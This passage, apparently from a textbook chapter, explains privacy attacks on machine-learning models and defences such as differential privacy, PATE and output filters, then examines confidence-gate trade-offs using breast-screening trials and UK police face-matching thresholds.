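An action cap limits how many people a faulty system can suspend, but a model can violate someone's privacy without taking any action. Controls against leaks of training data are better developed than controls against sensitive inferences, because leaks can be defined precisely and bounded mathematically.

### How a deployed model leaks

In a membership inference attack, described earlier, someone queries a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients' records to predict how they would respond to a drug. Anyone who can tell that a woman's record was in the training data learns that she has cancer.

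The attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. The difference is largest when a model overfits, meaning it learns details of individual records instead of general patterns. If the benefits office's model typically gave scores of 0.999 to its training claims and 0.93 to similar new ones, an attacker could submit a claim and guess that it was in the training data if it scored above 0.99. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more elaborate method used by Shokri and colleagues, who introduced membership inference. The attacker trains several imitations of the model, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the real model's answers resemble.

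Reconstruction recovers the contents of a record. For example, an attacker who knows everything about a claimant except her rent could submit her record with every plausible rent and see which version produces the output most typical of a training case. Repeated prompting can also make language models and image generators reproduce memorized training examples, so the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) places membership inference and reconstruction on a continuum.

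### Why hiding confidence scores isn't enough

Detailed confidence scores give an attacker more information, so an obvious control is to round the scores, add noise to them or show users only the predicted label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call defences that obscure the scores "confidence masking", and show that an attacker can recover much of the hidden information from labels alone.

In the model with a single input g, the gap in pounds between a claimant's deposits and her declared earnings, the label changes from "eligible" to "ineligible" at g = 200. An attacker who sees only labels can resubmit a claim with lower values of g until the label changes. A claim whose label changes after g is cut by £200 has a higher hidden score than one whose label changes after a cut of £50, so ranking these claims by the size of the cut gives the same order as ranking them by score. With one input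 and a range of £2,000, the attacker can find the size of the cut to within £10 using eight well-chosen queries, but models with many inputs require far more.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this idea on neural networks by making random changes to a record and counting how often the label stayed the same. On non-image data, their attack used 10,000 queries and came within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of attacks that used the scores. Two masking defences did little to stop label-only attacks. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also found that altering the scores doesn't work against attackers who use only labels.

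Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differential privacy and strong regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple, meaningfully reduced the leakage in their tests. However, they deliberately used small training sets and overfitted models, and every attack weakened as the training set grew.

### How serious is membership inference?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that researchers overestimate the threat from membership inference attacks and therefore sacrifice too much accuracy to prevent them. They say an attack is a real threat only if it reveals something sensitive, works on an accurate model that doesn't overfit, is reliable, and takes less computation than training the model. None of the attacks they reviewed met all four conditions.

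Their point about reliability is another case of the base-rate problem. If a share p of the people an attacker might test were in the training data, the share of his positive guesses that are right is

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

An attacker's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training members he correctly identifies, and his false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members he wrongly identifies as members. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports an attack with an FPR of 0.1%. Against models without privacy protection, its TPR was 0.43% on a set of shopping records and 1.14% on the CIFAR-10 images. If 10% of the records tested were members, 32% of the positive guesses would be right for the shopping records and 56% for CIFAR-10. Jebreel and colleagues require 95% of positive guesses to be right, which at this base rate would need a TPR at least 171 times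 the FPR.

That standard suits an attacker who needs proof. Much weaker evidence could harm a claimant, for example if an employer rejected her because there was a 56% chance that she had been investigated for fraud. An employer who already put the chance at 50% could reach 92% with the same attack. Average results can also hide a few unusual people who are much easier to identify. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that some records remain vulnerable even when a model doesn't overfit.

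Their condition about sensitive information is also almost impossible to meet. They say an attacker can be sure of someone's private attribute only if the training data covers the whole population, but in that case everyone already knows that person is a member. They also say that membership itself can be sensitive, as with records from an addiction clinic.

Membership inference is harder on large language models, which are trained on each example only a few times among a huge number of others. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest attacks on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but in practical settings it ranked a training example above one from outside the training data less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Current commercial models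 are much larger than those tested. Even where membership inference is weak, a model may still repeat particular memorized passages.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The idea behind differential privacy is that if one patient's record barely affects what a model learns, the model can't have memorized it, as *Privacy and machine learning* (2018) explains. The formal definition concerns a randomized procedure M, which could be the whole training process or a single answer to a question. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

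P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Adding or changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small extra probability δ. The same limit applies in the other direction because D and D′ can swap places. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

The inequality limits membership inference. Let S be the set of outputs that would lead an attacker to say that a woman's record was in the data. The left side is then the probability that he says so when her record was in the data. The right side limits that probability using his false-alarm rate, which is the probability that he says so when her record wasn't in the data. The table shows the limits when δ is 0.

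| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR if FPR is 0.1% | Highest certainty for an attacker who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% | 45% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Nearly 100% | 99.7% |

Researchers often use ε values as high as 8, at which the guarantee alone provides little protection. In practice, attacks usually succeed much less than the guarantee allows. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, private training with an ε of 2 or 4 reduced the attack's true positive rate to between 0.07% and 0.15%, about the same as guessing. Unlike the guarantee, which covers the worst possible data and attacker, a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

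An office also has to check what counts as one record. If a claimant has 12 monthly claims in the data and the guarantee covers each claim at ε = 1, the guarantee for her as a person is weaker, at ε = 12.

### Working through a privacy budget

Suppose a researcher asks the benefits office how many claimants have some characteristic. One person can change the answer by at most 1, so the office can protect each claimant by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/ε. The average error is also 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, the answer is off by 100 claimants on average, which is tolerable for a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 50 useless.

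Each answer leaks a little information, so the office sets a total privacy budget of ε = 1. The simplest way to track how much has been used is to add up the ε values of the answers. At ε = 0.01 per answer, the budget allows 100 answers. The office could instead give 10 answers at ε = 0.1 each, with an average error of 10 claimants per answer.

Simple addition assumes that every answer reveals as much as possible and that all the answers point the same way. With random noise, some answers suggest that a person's record is in the data and others suggest that it isn't, so they partly cancel out. The advanced composition theorem accounts for this. For k answers that cost ε each, the total is

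ε_total = ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, 337 answers bring the total privacy loss to 0.999, and the 338th would exceed the budget. The office can give more than three times as many answers because it accepts a one-in-a-million allowance for the limit to fail.

The advantage of advanced composition depends on the privacy loss from each answer. At 0.005 per answer, it allows about 1,350 answers while simple addition allows 200, but at 0.1 per answer it allows only 3 while simple addition allows 10. The office can calculate both limits before it starts and use the higher one. The privacy budget has to cover all users together, because two researchers with 337 answers each could combine them.

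### Filters that stop the answers

The theorem behind the figure of 337 applies only if the office fixes the number of answers and the privacy loss allowed for each in advance. But analysts often decide what to ask next after seeing earlier answers, and they may want to allow more privacy loss for some answers than for others. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) presents two tools for this situation. A privacy filter tracks the privacy loss so far and halts access before the total exceeds a preset limit. A privacy odometer has no preset limit and reports an upper bound on the privacy loss so far.

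*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) states that, when privacy losses are simply added, the filter allows each new query only if the total, including that query's own loss, stays within the budget. *DDUO* (2021) describes software that uses filters to halt a computation in this way.

Rogers and colleagues proved that the advanced formula isn't always valid when the privacy loss allowed for each answer is chosen along the way. Their filter is valid and its limit grows at the same rate, but it has larger constants, so it would stop the office before 337 answers. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) removed this disadvantage with filters that match advanced composition, including its constants. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that a filter based on a more detailed measure of privacy loss can fail when an analyst chooses later queries based on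 earlier answers.

A filter also needs a fallback, since a system that has used up its privacy budget can't answer even urgent questions. Someone could exhaust the budget on purpose by asking trivial questions.

### Private training and private prediction

The benefits office scores about 333 claims a day. If each score had a privacy loss of 0.01, a privacy budget that allows 337 answers would run out on the second day. An office that needs unlimited predictions can apply the budget to training instead.

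*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). A neural network is trained through many small adjustments. For each one, DP-SGD selects a random batch of records and calculates how each record would change the model (its gradient). It shrinks any gradient larger than a fixed limit (clipping) so that no record has too much influence, then adds random noise and adjusts the model. Software called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from all the adjustments.

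After training, the model can make any number of predictions without further privacy loss for the training data. This follows from a property called post-processing, which means that no calculation on a private output can weaken its guarantee unless the calculation uses the private data again. Retraining does use the data again, so an office that retrained each month on the same claims at ε = 1 would reach a total ε of 12 after a year under simple addition. The guarantee also does not cover new claimants' records, which the model uses to score them.

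Private prediction keeps the ordinary models secret and adds noise to each answer. The office doesn't have to change how it trains the models, but every answer uses up part of the privacy budget. The method suits a system that gives few answers, or one that uses its answers to train another model.

| | Private training | Private prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise goes | Into the training process | Into each answer |
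| What spends the budget | Each training run | Each answer |
| When the budget is spent | The office can't retrain on the same data | The system can't answer |
| Can the office publish the model? | Yes | No |

### PATE, a gate for privacy and accuracy

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) uses private prediction to train a model that the office can publish. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) improved PATE by adding a gate called the confident aggregator.

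The office would divide its records into, say, 250 separate groups and train one "teacher" model on each. If each person's records are all in one group, she can affect only one teacher. For a new case, the teachers vote on the label, and the aggregator takes two steps:

1. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count. If the result is below a threshold T, it gives no answer.
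2. Otherwise, it adds fresh noise with a smaller standard deviation, σ₂, to each label's votes and returns the label with the highest total.

Papernot and colleagues used T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40 with 250 teachers in one test. With those settings, a claim on which the teachers split 240 to 10 has about a 60% chance of passing the first step, and the noise in the second step then almost never changes the answer. A claim on which they split 130 to 120 has a 32% chance of passing, and if it passes, the minority label wins 43% of the time. The first step is imprecise for any one claim because the check itself has to be private.

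When nearly all the teachers agree, changing one vote almost never changes the answer, so the answer reveals very little about any individual. When they are evenly split, one vote may decide the result, so the answer reveals more and is also more likely to be wrong. The aggregator saves privacy budget and avoids errors by refusing to answer in those cases.

The organization then uses the answers to label public data for training a "student" model, the only model it releases. Once the student is trained, its predictions cause no further privacy loss. The table compares students trained using the confident aggregator to models trained without privacy protection.

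| Data | Answers used | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers in photographs | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Census records | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| 150 printed symbols | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

For the house numbers, the original version of PATE used only 1,000 answers but had an ε of 8.19, and its student was less accurate (90.7%). For the printed symbols, the paper's text reports an accuracy of 73.5% at an ε of 1.02, which differs from the figures in its table.

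These low values of ε depend on how strongly the teachers agree, which is itself private information, so an organization can't simply publish the exact ε. Papernot and colleagues add noise to ε too, which raises it by less than 50%.

PATE requires a lot of data. For the printed symbols, each of 5,000 teachers had about 13,000 training images. If the benefits office divided one month's 10,000 claims among 250 teachers, each would get 40 claims, including about one from an ineligible claimant. The teachers would probably predict that almost everyone was eligible. The aggregator treats agreement among teachers as confidence, so it can't detect mistakes that they all share.

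### Output filters, query limits and blocked inferences

Many organizations can't retrain a model they bought from a supplier, so they put controls around it instead. These controls can stop careless disclosures and simple attacks, but none provides the kind of guarantee that differential privacy does.

An output filter checks a text model's answers and blocks those that match training text or contain patterns such as National Insurance numbers. Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations, and pattern matching misses facts with no fixed form, such as a claimant having left her husband in March. Matching against training text also requires a copy or fingerprint of that text, which the organization then has to protect. If the filter blocks only sentences that appear in the training data, its refusals can also leak information, because an attacker can get the model to write a sentence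 and learn from the refusal that the sentence was in the data.

Query limits make some attacks slow. At 100 queries a day, the 10,000-query attack would take 100 days for one record unless the attacker used several accounts. But when Choquette-Choo and colleagues shifted an image by one pixel in each direction, their attack needed only five queries, although it was less accurate than attacks that used the scores. An attacker can also guess from a single label that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and outsiders, that guess is right this often:

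1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

An attacker can guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model predicts it correctly. If the model is right on 98% of training records and 88% of new ones, the attacker is right 55% of the time on an equal mix of the two. Each guess takes only one query. A query limit restricts the number of answers but not what each one reveals, so it isn't a privacy budget.

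Sensitive inferences, such as a prediction that a claimant is pregnant, need a different control. The office can forbid the model to predict pregnancy and remove the pregnancy field from its data. But the remaining dates and addresses may still show a pattern that accompanies pregnancy, and this pattern may affect the fraud score, just as surnames revealed religion and caste in the solar-loan example. The office can remove the dates and addresses too, but the model may then be less accurate on other claims.

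A block also has to apply to everyone. If a chatbot declined to discuss pregnancy only when a claimant's record suggested she was pregnant, the refusal would reveal the inference. The office can't check whether its scores still reflect pregnancy without knowing which claimants in a sample were pregnant, so the test itself requires sensitive data. The most dependable block is to leave out data the task doesn't need and restrict who sees the scores.

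### What private training costs in accuracy

The loss of accuracy from differential privacy varies widely with the task. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that DP-SGD reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, while the same kind of network can exceed 95% without DP-SGD. The paper's method reached 82.96%, but it protects only the images, not their labels. For the benefits office, the label is whether a claimant was found ineligible, which may be the most sensitive fact in her record.

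Privacy protection can reduce accuracy much less when a model starts with general knowledge from other data. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) used differential privacy while training language models to answer questions better. The table shows how much the models' accuracy improved.

| Questions | Gain with privacy | Gain without privacy | Share of the gain kept |
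|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.51 points | 2.96 points | 85% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.60 points | 4.02 points | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 4.71 points | 10.52 points | 45% |

Tightening ε from 8 to 1 lowered MATH scores by at most about 1.2 points. The extra noise may have done so little damage because there was little to gain on MATH to begin with. Only the CommonsenseQA result clearly shows that private training lowers performance, and even that result may understate the loss, because the non-private run used settings chosen for private training.

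Mokhtari and colleagues warn that results on ordinary photographs may not carry over to medical images. Researchers often train a model on public photographs first and then privately on CIFAR-10, which contains similar pictures. Chest X-rays look very different from most public images, so public data may help a hospital less. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore propose chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye as standard tests. They also note that mistakes in privacy proofs are easy to make, and that a better privacy accountant, the method used to calculate ε, can give a lower value for the same training. A buyer should ask how a supplier calculated its ε and who checked it.

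### Why small groups lose more

Private training tends to reduce accuracy most for groups with few records. In ordinary training, a rare case that the model gets badly wrong produces a large gradient, which moves the model towards the right answer. Private training clips that gradient, which makes the correction smaller, and adds noise that can obscure what remains.

Suppose a batch contains 200 claims from ordinary employees and two from freelance translators. Clipping limits each claim's influence on the model to 1, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 10. If the employees' claims all push the model in the same direction, their combined influence is 20 times the size of the noise, while the translators' is at most a fifth of it. More training would average out some of the noise, but it would also use more of the privacy budget.

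The guarantee makes some of this loss unavoidable. If a model changed its predictions noticeably because of one unusual claimant, those predictions would reveal that she was in the data. An office can reduce the harm by collecting more records from small groups, but more noise or tighter clipping would make it worse. The office should measure a private model's accuracy for each group before using the model.

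### What privacy does to confidence gates

An organization might hope to offset the lost accuracy by referring more cases to people. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) measured coverage, the share of cases a private model could decide while matching the accuracy of a non-private model that decided all of them. The paper compared several confidence scores on four image datasets. The table shows the coverage for ordinary softmax scores and for scores based on agreement among versions of the model saved during training.

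| Images | Softmax, ε = 3 | Softmax, ε = 1 | Saved versions, ε = 3 | Saved versions, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 80% | 65% | 84% | 73% |
| House numbers | 67% | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| Traffic signs | 71% | 13% | 83% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 0% | 20% | 4% |

At ε = 1, a private model with the better gate would still have to refer 70% of the traffic signs and 96% of the CIFAR-10 images. A benefits office with limited caseworker time could not handle that many referrals. A newer system might do better by starting from public training data, which these models did not have.

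Lower accuracy explains only part of the loss. The researchers measured the average gap between each gate and a perfect gate for a model of the same accuracy. For the saved versions on CIFAR-10, this gap grew from 0.009 without privacy to 0.152 at ε = 1. The gates were therefore worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions when the models were private.

Rabanser and colleagues illustrated the reason with 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another. A model trained without privacy protection classified the distant point correctly. All the private models got it wrong, and those with stronger privacy were more confident in the wrong answer. A confidence gate would not send such a mistake for review. In the benefits office, the distant point could represent the freelance translator with the overdue payment, who would be more likely to get a wrong prediction and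 less likely to have it reviewed.

Differential privacy also changes the choice of confidence score. Ensembles did best in Rabanser and Papernot's non-private tests, but each model in an ensemble uses the training data again. To keep the total at ε = 1, each of five models would have an ε of about 0.45 and would need more noise. Saved versions come from a single training run, so comparing them does not increase ε.

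An office that uses private past claims to set its threshold also has to account for that step, because the privacy guarantee for the training process doesn't cover it.

### Monitoring logs hold personal data

Monitoring works best with detailed records, but a log of claims, scores and decisions can expose more personal information than the model does. Differential privacy in training does not protect personal details in such a log. The GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than they need it.

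One barrier to monitoring that Rao and colleagues collected is that removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and activity details can still identify a user. Another is that organizations may be legally unable to share logs containing personal data without consent, which makes outside checks harder. Rao and colleagues also cite Tamkin and colleagues, who describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity.

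For some kinds of monitoring, the benefits office can store totals instead of individual records. If about 1,000 claims a month come from self-employed people, the noise added to protect privacy at ε = 0.1 would put the count off by 10 on average, or 1%, so the office could still see a large change. The same noise would make a count of 20 people nearly useless, so the office could miss a problem in a small group. Totals also can't show whether a particular decision was wrong. Auditors need full records to check that, but at 20 random audits a day, they need them for only about 6% of claims.

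Correcting mistakes is harder to reconcile with deletion, because the office needs to find everyone a fault affected. In the monitoring example, the office took about 190 days to detect a rise in errors in a small group. If it deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have no record of the people wrongly suspended in the first 100 days. It could delete bank details early and keep only the claim number, the action and the software version for longer, under restricted access. It could then find the affected claimants, but it would have to ask them for their evidence again.

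## Measured benefits, costs and uneven effects of gating

A stricter confidence gate prevents some wrong actions, but it also holds back some right ones and gives people more cases to decide. The gain from tightening a gate is

net gain = wrong actions prevented × harm of each − right actions withheld × value of each − cases referred × cost of each referral

An error rate reflects only the wrong actions, so it can't show where to set the threshold. Suppose the benefits office raises the score above which its software suspends claims from 0.80 to 0.95. The software then stops suspending the 70 claims that score 0.90, 63 of which are from ineligible claimants. The share of automatic suspensions that are wrong falls from 6.7% to 2.0% whatever the office does with those 70 claims, but the month's cost can rise or fall.

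| What happens to the 70 claims | Wrongful suspensions | Wrongful payments | Reviews | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software suspends them (threshold of 0.80) | 8 | 188 | 0 | 1,100 |
| The office pays them | 1 | 251 | 0 | 1,275 |
| A caseworker who makes no mistakes decides them | 1 | 188 | 70 | 1,030 |

Paying the 70 claims prevents 7 wrongful suspensions but adds 63 wrongful payments. Reviewing them saves 70 units, or fewer if caseworkers make mistakes. An office that looked only at the error rate would keep raising the threshold until the software suspended nobody.

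The office's figures are invented, but breast-screening programmes record real figures on how many cancers they find, how many healthy women they give false alarms and how many scans their radiologists read.

### Three gates in breast screening

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each woman's scan. If they find something suspicious, the programme recalls her for more tests. Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal scans. AI software can rate each scan's risk, and programmes can then give less attention to scans rated low-risk.

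Three large studies tested this in different ways. In a Spanish trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), scans rated low risk went unread in the AI strategy. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and all others to one (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report MASAI's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In PRAIM, a German study, the software tagged low-risk scans as "normal", but two radiologists still read them (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

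| | Spanish trial | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 31,301 | 105,934 | 463,094 |
| Radiologists who read a low-risk scan | None | One | Two |
| Basis of the comparison | Both strategies on every scan | Random assignment of women | Radiologists' own choice of when to use the AI |
| Reading work | 63.6% less | 44% less | Not measured without AI |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 7.3 and 6.3 | 29% more with AI | 6.7 and 5.7, after adjustment |
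| Recalls or false alarms, with and without AI | 5.5% and 4.8% recalled | False alarms for 1.5% of women without cancer in both groups | 3.7% and 3.8% recalled, after adjustment |

Of the three trials, only the Spanish one tested leaving low-risk scans unread by any radiologist. Radiologists read the remaining scans twice with help from the AI. Leaving scans unread can't reveal extra cancers, so the rise in detection presumably came from the AI's help with the other scans. The trial therefore measured the effect of the whole strategy but not how much the gate contributed.

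For every 1,000 women, the AI strategy found one more cancer and recalled seven more women, so about six more women had tests that found no cancer. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. The researchers had set a limit on how much higher the AI strategy's recall rate could be, and the result failed this noninferiority test. The trial's abstract reports the failure, but a news report by Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, says that the strategy passed.

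The recall problem depended on the type of scan. ScreenPoint Medical, which supplies the software, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that the study included 17,333 ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 scans by tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles. For every 1,000 women who had ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers and recalled 13 more women. With tomosynthesis, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same, while reading work fell by 65.5%. A programme that uses tomosynthesis might therefore reduce reading work without recalling more women.

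Comparing both strategies on the same scans removes differences between groups of women. However, every woman also had a standard double reading, which could catch a cancer in a scan that the AI strategy left unread. The trial therefore can't show what would happen to women if a programme relied on the AI strategy alone.

### Cancers that screening misses

MASAI measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. Counting them is a useful check on a gate because a high detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the gate missed.

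The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports this as a 12% reduction. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The upper end is below the 20% increase that the trial had set in advance as its limit. The trial can therefore support the claim that the AI strategy wasn't much worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

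Other results favour the AI strategy more clearly. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that had grown beyond an early size (38 compared with 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

MASAI is the strongest of the three for comparing two ways of running a programme because it used random assignment. But since at least one radiologist read every scan, it doesn't show that leaving scans unread is safe. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of machine, in one country. The trial also didn't include data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the gate works equally well across those groups.

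### What the German radiologists would have missed

PRAIM is the largest study but the hardest to interpret, because radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer. They used it more often on scans that the software classified as normal, which made up 59.4% of the AI group and 53.3% of the comparison group. The groups also had different mixes of radiologists.

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for both differences. The adjustment changed the AI group's detection rate from 8% higher to 17.6% higher, and its recall rate from 16% higher to 2.5% lower. The researchers also ran a placebo check, which should have shown no effect if the adjustment worked. The difference was only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from 9.9% lower to 11.6% higher, so a sizeable bias could remain.

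More than half of the estimated gain in detection was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 0.6 more of these cases and 0.4 more invasive cancers, though the difference in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Some in situ cases would never become dangerous, so finding more of them is a less certain benefit than finding more invasive cancers.

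PRAIM also had a "safety net" that directed more human attention to risky scans instead of taking it away from safe ones. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the area. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the study's whole estimated gain, although the second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

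Because radiologists still read the scans tagged "normal", PRAIM gives an estimate of what they would miss by skipping them. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women with "normal" tags, and 20 had cancer. If nobody had read these 154,891 scans:

- The programme would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers it found, or 1.2%.
- It would have spared 1,885 women without cancer a recall, about 94 for each missed cancer.
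- It would have saved about 3,400 hours of reading, if both radiologists took the average of 39 seconds per scan.

This choice is better by error rate alone because the programme would make 1,865 fewer mistakes, but a woman with one of the 20 cancers would see it differently. The programme has to judge whether fewer false alarms and 170 hours of radiologists' time are worth more than finding one more cancer, and it could use those hours to find cancers elsewhere. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that a programme that skipped all the "normal" scans would still find 16.7% more cancers than standard reading and recall 15% fewer women. This estimate assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study.

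Reviews of the wider research support the savings in work more consistently than the gains in detection. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which pooled more than a million examinations, found that gates of this kind cut initial reads by 44% to 70% and recalls by an average of 11%. Detection barely changed across all the uses of AI it covered. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) found a 22% gain in detection in non-randomized studies and a 13% gain in three randomized or paired trials, where the range ran from 17% lower to 55% higher. They warn that hidden differences between groups would produce this pattern.

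A threshold that works in one programme may also fail in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibration. A programme that kept the old threshold would not have got the balance of work, recalls and missed cancers it had chosen.

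### A police threshold raised and then lowered

British police use face-matching software to search about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns photographs that score above a similarity threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. A wrong match can harm someone in the database who has nothing to do with the crime.

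In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that the facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and that the council reversed the change the following month.

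A later test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), shows how much the threshold matters. Scientists searched about 180,000 custody photographs for matches to pictures of 401 actors, extras and police cadets. A false match means the software returned someone when the person in the search picture wasn't in the database.

| Ethnicity of the person in the picture | False matches at a threshold of 0.8 | Correct matches at a threshold of 0.9 |
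|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the average for Black people obscures the much higher rate for women. At 0.9, there were no false matches in 3,914 searches, but the software found 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with almost all of them without a threshold. The stricter threshold removed the difference in false-match rates, but it also made the software better at finding people from some groups than others.

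Police forces objected to the loss of leads. According to the documents, the higher threshold had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The loss matters because a missed match can leave a dangerous person free. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure that harm, because a possible match may be wrong.

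The higher threshold cut the number of searches that produced a lead from 56 to 14 in every 100. Suppose all 14 remaining leads included the right person. If 50 of the original 56 did too, the change removed 36 good leads and 6 bad ones. If only 20 did, it removed 6 good leads and 36 bad ones. To tell these cases apart, the police would have needed to record how often investigators confirmed a match before and after the change.

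The laboratory's test suggests a small loss of good leads, but the laboratory used mostly clear pictures and notes that poorer images may need a different threshold. The Home Office and the NPCC have refused to disclose the current setting. The Home Office says this setting returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. It must therefore be looser than 0.9, at which the laboratory measured a rate of 91.9%.

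The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a match and look for other evidence before acting on it. It has also bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups, and it asked the police inspectorate to examine the system. Human review may well stop many wrong matches, but the laboratory didn't test it, and the evidence on automation bias is a reason to measure how many it stops. A better algorithm would be a stronger remedy, because it could reduce bias without losing as many leads.

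Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The APCC (2025), which represents police and crime commissioners, said police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. It knew of no individual case in which the bias had done harm, but said this was "more by luck than design". By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match.

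The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The delay matters because the police notice when they lose leads, while people in the database bear the harm from false matches and may never learn why an officer contacted them. Without an outside check, the people choosing the threshold are likely to give more weight to lost leads than to false matches.

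### How a gate can widen the gap between groups

The higher police threshold reduced one form of bias, but a stricter gate can also worsen inequality. Suppose the benefits office's software decides 1,000 claims, 900 from employees and 100 from self-employed people. It has learned that irregular bank deposits suggest undeclared earnings. This is often true for employees, but self-employed people normally have irregular deposits, so the software makes many confident mistakes about them. The office then adds a confidence gate.

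| | Employees | Self-employed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without a gate | 810 of 900 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Right with a gate | 693 of 700 (99%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 729 of 750 (97%) |
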